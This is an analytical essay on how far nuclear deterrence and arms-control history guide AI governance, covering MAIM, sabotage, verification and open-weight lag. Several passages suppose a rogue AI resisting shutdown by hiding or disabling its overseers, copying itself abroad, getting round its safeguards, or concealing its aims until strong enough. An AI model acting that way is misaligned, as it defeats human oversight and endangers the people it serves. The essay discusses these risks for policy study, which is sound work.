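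Giving up the claim of necessity changes what advocates have to show. If a treaty is the only way to survive, almost any sacrifice for it is justified, but if it is one of several ways to reduce the risk, its advocates have to compare it with the others and count its own dangers, including the risk of war over enforcement. The essay on 2030 makes this kind of comparison. It treats a verified pause in AI development as a serious option, but points out that a pause might entrench the leading companies, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that already had the bomb, and that intrusive inspections could concentrate power. Kraus thinks less drastic measures than a ban could also be valuable, especially if superintelligence turns out to be fairly easy to align. If aligning it is very hard, those measures may achieve little, and the argument for a ban becomes much stronger.

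## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI break down?

A bomb has no aims of its own, so whatever kept governments from using nuclear weapons after 1945 worked by influencing people, including presidents, generals, submarine crews and voters. The nuclear record is a fair guide to the AI dangers that would also come from people's decisions, such as one government using AI to attack another, but a much poorer guide to an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes.

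### Deterring a machine

To deter an attacker, a government has to know who the attacker is, threaten something the attacker values, be able to carry out the threat, and leave the attacker alone if no attack comes. American threats against Khrushchev met all these conditions.

Threats might not deter a rogue AI system. In "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND ran four times with different players, participants acted as senior officials advising the president about a massive cyberattack. The government in the scenario struggled to work out who was behind it, and nobody can threaten an unknown attacker. Even a known AI attacker would have no cities to lose. If it had copied itself onto computers in several countries, destroying one copy would do it little harm.

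Companies retrain and replace their AI models every few months regardless of their behavior, so a system that wanted to keep its present goals might gain little by behaving well. The threat of a shutdown could still restrain a system that expected people to catch it misbehaving. But the threat would also give that system a reason to hide, or to disable whoever could shut it down, much as fear of a surprise attack gave governments a reason to strike first when their bombers were easy to destroy.

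### Deterrence between governments

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A safe attack would require destroying practically all the enemy's weapons at once, or intercepting whatever the enemy fired in return. The defender can use decoys, vary its movements at random, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb, and the attacker can never test its plan under realistic conditions. Fearon concludes that even a country with an enormous economic and military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

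He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups, who are harder to deter than states, make biological or chemical weapons. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

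Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. MAIM avoids the problem of deterring a machine because it is meant to deter the people who would build one.

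A country that alone had superintelligence might dominate everyone else, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to accept neither risk and to sabotage any project that came close, first by covertly spoiling training runs, then perhaps by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by destroying data centres. If every government expected this, none would dare try to build superintelligence alone.

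*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotaging the leading AI projects would be feasible. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing the next generation of AI.

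A group of RAND analysts led by Iskander Rehman objected that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Suppose a successful nuclear attack would gain the attacker 100, in arbitrary units, and retaliation would lose it 1,000. If the chance of retaliation is above 10%, the attacker should expect to lose more than it gains. Now suppose that superintelligence is also worth 100, the project costs 5, and rivals threaten only to wreck the project. The country should carry on unless the chance of sabotage is above 95%. So sabotage has to be nearly certain to deter a country, unlike the retaliation that Brodie described.

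Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant country would face further escalation and would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down. They want MAIM to hold only for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

Another objection is that governments could not tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes how they could act needlessly or miss a real threat. American officials might notice China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service and order sabotage. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new way of designing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Spying is no simple remedy,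 because agents who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he also writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither country being able to strike first without suffering retaliation. The history supports him, because deterrence was least stable in the 1950s, when bombers were easy to destroy, and MAIM would deliberately keep AI projects about as vulnerable as those bombers were.

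Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM never depended on retaliation, and that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects with or without a doctrine. They are probably right about the temptation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that such a standoff may be the default. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game that the United States and China play once, and finds that both choose sabotage although both would grow faster by cooperating. But a strong temptation to attack does not make a standoff stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack would remain.

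Mazarr would rather have the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and make their societies better able to withstand AI-assisted attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. These ideas are closer to the second-strike forces of the 1960s, because a country that can survive an attack has less reason to panic. They offer much less protection against a rogue system that a country builds itself.

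### Zaidi and Dafoe's list

In their 2021 study of the Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe warned that nuclear technology is in some ways a poor analogy for AI:

| | Nuclear technology | AI, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States controlled and funded it in its first decades | Mostly private companies, likely to press on whatever governments do |
| Secrecy | Heavy, though the basic science was known | International, widely held and public |
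| Spread | A few places, with unclear economic value | In use around the world, with lower barriers to entry |
| Visibility of the danger | Fairly easy to understand | Subtle, dependent on theory or fantastic-seeming |
| Safety | Bombs and power plants do not adapt | Complex adaptive systems, so accidents are harder to manage |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests and missiles, and control the supply chain with little disruption | Harder |
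| Strategic value | Levels off once a country has a secure second strike | No obvious plateau |

Secrecy has changed most since 2021. Leading American developers now keep their models' weights private (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Some Chinese companies publish theirs. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot AI announced that it would release the weights of its Kimi K3 model for other organisations to host and modify. The best AI is therefore more secret than it was in 2021, while AI with slightly older abilities is available to almost anyone.

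Building a leading AI model from scratch now takes an enormous amount of hardware, but adapting one that someone else has released takes far less.

The danger of AI is easier to discuss than it once was, and hundreds of AI and policy experts have signed a statement that ranks controlling AI alongside preventing nuclear war. But AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich warns against overstating this difference. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and governments took more than a decade after Hiroshima to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

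Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were much more directly opposed than the great powers were in 2021. This difference has shrunk as the rivalry between the United States and China has intensified.

The missing plateau is the most important item on the list. The plateau for nuclear weapons helped make the arms treaties of the 1970s possible. If a secret AI project could leap ahead of every rival, cheating would be as advantageous as Dunn feared in 1946. Fearon's argument implies a partial plateau, since past some point better AI still would not let a country invade a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, and nobody can yet settle the question.

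### Four years and three months

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 1,505 days after the United States did. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long AI models with downloadable weights take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of AI progress.

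By Raschka's measure, the lead in AI is about a sixteenth as long as the American lead in atomic bombs was. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading models, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

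The American nuclear lead and the lead of closed AI models over open ones are not quite comparable. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real AI lead is probably longer. Kimi had also matched only a three-month-old score, and the best closed model had since improved. Similarly, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes the Soviet Union as achieving parity after roughly four years, but one test in 1949 did not give it an arsenal like the American one. However, the Soviet test added one government to the list of nuclear powers, whereas released weights are available to anyone who can run them, and nobody can take them back.

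With a lead this short, no country has the kind of monopoly the United States could bargain with in 1946. Near-equality might make agreement easier. In a 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the bomb's spread. But Hatz also cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

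A short lead in AI might also grow into a long one. Sam Altman has suggested that AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year. If one developer reached that speed 93 days before anyone else, it could make about two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

Altman and other AI executives have cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the idea in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* for three reasons. AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most politically important use of nuclear fission is a weapon. AI also has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that a few governments can withhold. Finally, even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually.

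Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium. One company in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, using machines from one company in the Netherlands. But Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China, expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up in time, and note that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

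This is a good case against treating all AI like bomb material, but a weaker one against a treaty that covers only superintelligence, since Horowitz and Kahn concede that a breakthrough there might give its owner a sudden and lasting advantage. They also make nuclear controls sound simpler than they were. Uranium ore proved too common to control, so later efforts concentrated on enrichment and plutonium. Röhrlich adds that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work was not inherent in the technology. Governments had to negotiate it, and most proliferation crises have been arguments about where it lay.

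Hatz's review examines 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. The works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits: the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is harder to track than uranium, and AI changes faster than institutions do.

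Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because much of its value does not depend on the two technologies being alike. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of mistakes such as the Baruch Plan, and it makes bold proposals respectable by showing that governments once considered them. This is fair, but the third use needs care, since a respectable plan can still fail. The review can't show how well the analogy works on balance, because Hatz included only works that set out to learn something from nuclear history. People who thought there was nothing to learn would rarely appear in it.

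### Treaties, locks and taboos

A satellite can count missile silos because a silo has one purpose. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is used to design weapons or answer customers' questions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI is therefore in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are so mixed that inspectors would need to see a country's military and economic secrets. Stalin's government objected to inspectors for similar reasons, though inspections would have exposed far less of its economy. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to carry distinguishing marks, such as special hardware.

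Chips are easier to inspect than software. Baker, in a study that Hatz reviews, argues that checking chips could make inspection no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed before. But chips give off no radiation, and a thief can copy a finished model's weights without moving any chips.

The coded locks on nuclear weapons have rough counterparts in the restrictions and monitoring that developers put on AI. But a capable AI system might try to get around its safeguards, which a bomb cannot do. Sharing such safeguards with a rival is also awkward. Ding, another researcher in Hatz's review, studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing, and found that sharing complex devices required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

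Hotlines would be easy to copy for AI and would help with misunderstandings between governments. The taboo against using nuclear weapons would be much harder to copy, because people use AI every day and companies want them to use more of it. Narrower norms are possible, such as the agreement between Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

### Where AI may have the advantage

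AI's usefulness makes it hard to ban, but it also gives many people a reason to make it safe. A company that sells AI loses customers if its product ignores instructions, so it has a motive to work on at least the part of alignment that customers notice. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) describes AI development as a long effort across a whole society, not a project with a clear end like building a bomb. If that is right, governments will have many chances to correct their mistakes.

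People can also learn from the minor failures of AI systems, which already happen all the time, whereas nobody could learn to prevent nuclear war by fighting small ones. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because operators had to report incidents and investigators studied them, and some of the works in Hatz's review recommend the same for AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with lesser emergencies along the way. That would give people time to build substitutes, but a system that hid its aims until it was strong enough to succeed would provide no such warnings.

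An atomic bomb is of little use for stopping another, but AI can help defend against AI, for instance by finding weaknesses in software so that engineers can repair them. Mazarr notes that Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to usually favour the attacker. They may be right about biological weapons, because human bodies are much harder to repair than software.

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones by about three months, which helps defenders a little. If a closed model can find the flaws in a power company's software, the company has that long to fix them before anyone can download a model of similar ability. The delay doesn't help against a rival government with an equally good private model, and it wouldn't help if the attacker were the most capable AI system itself.
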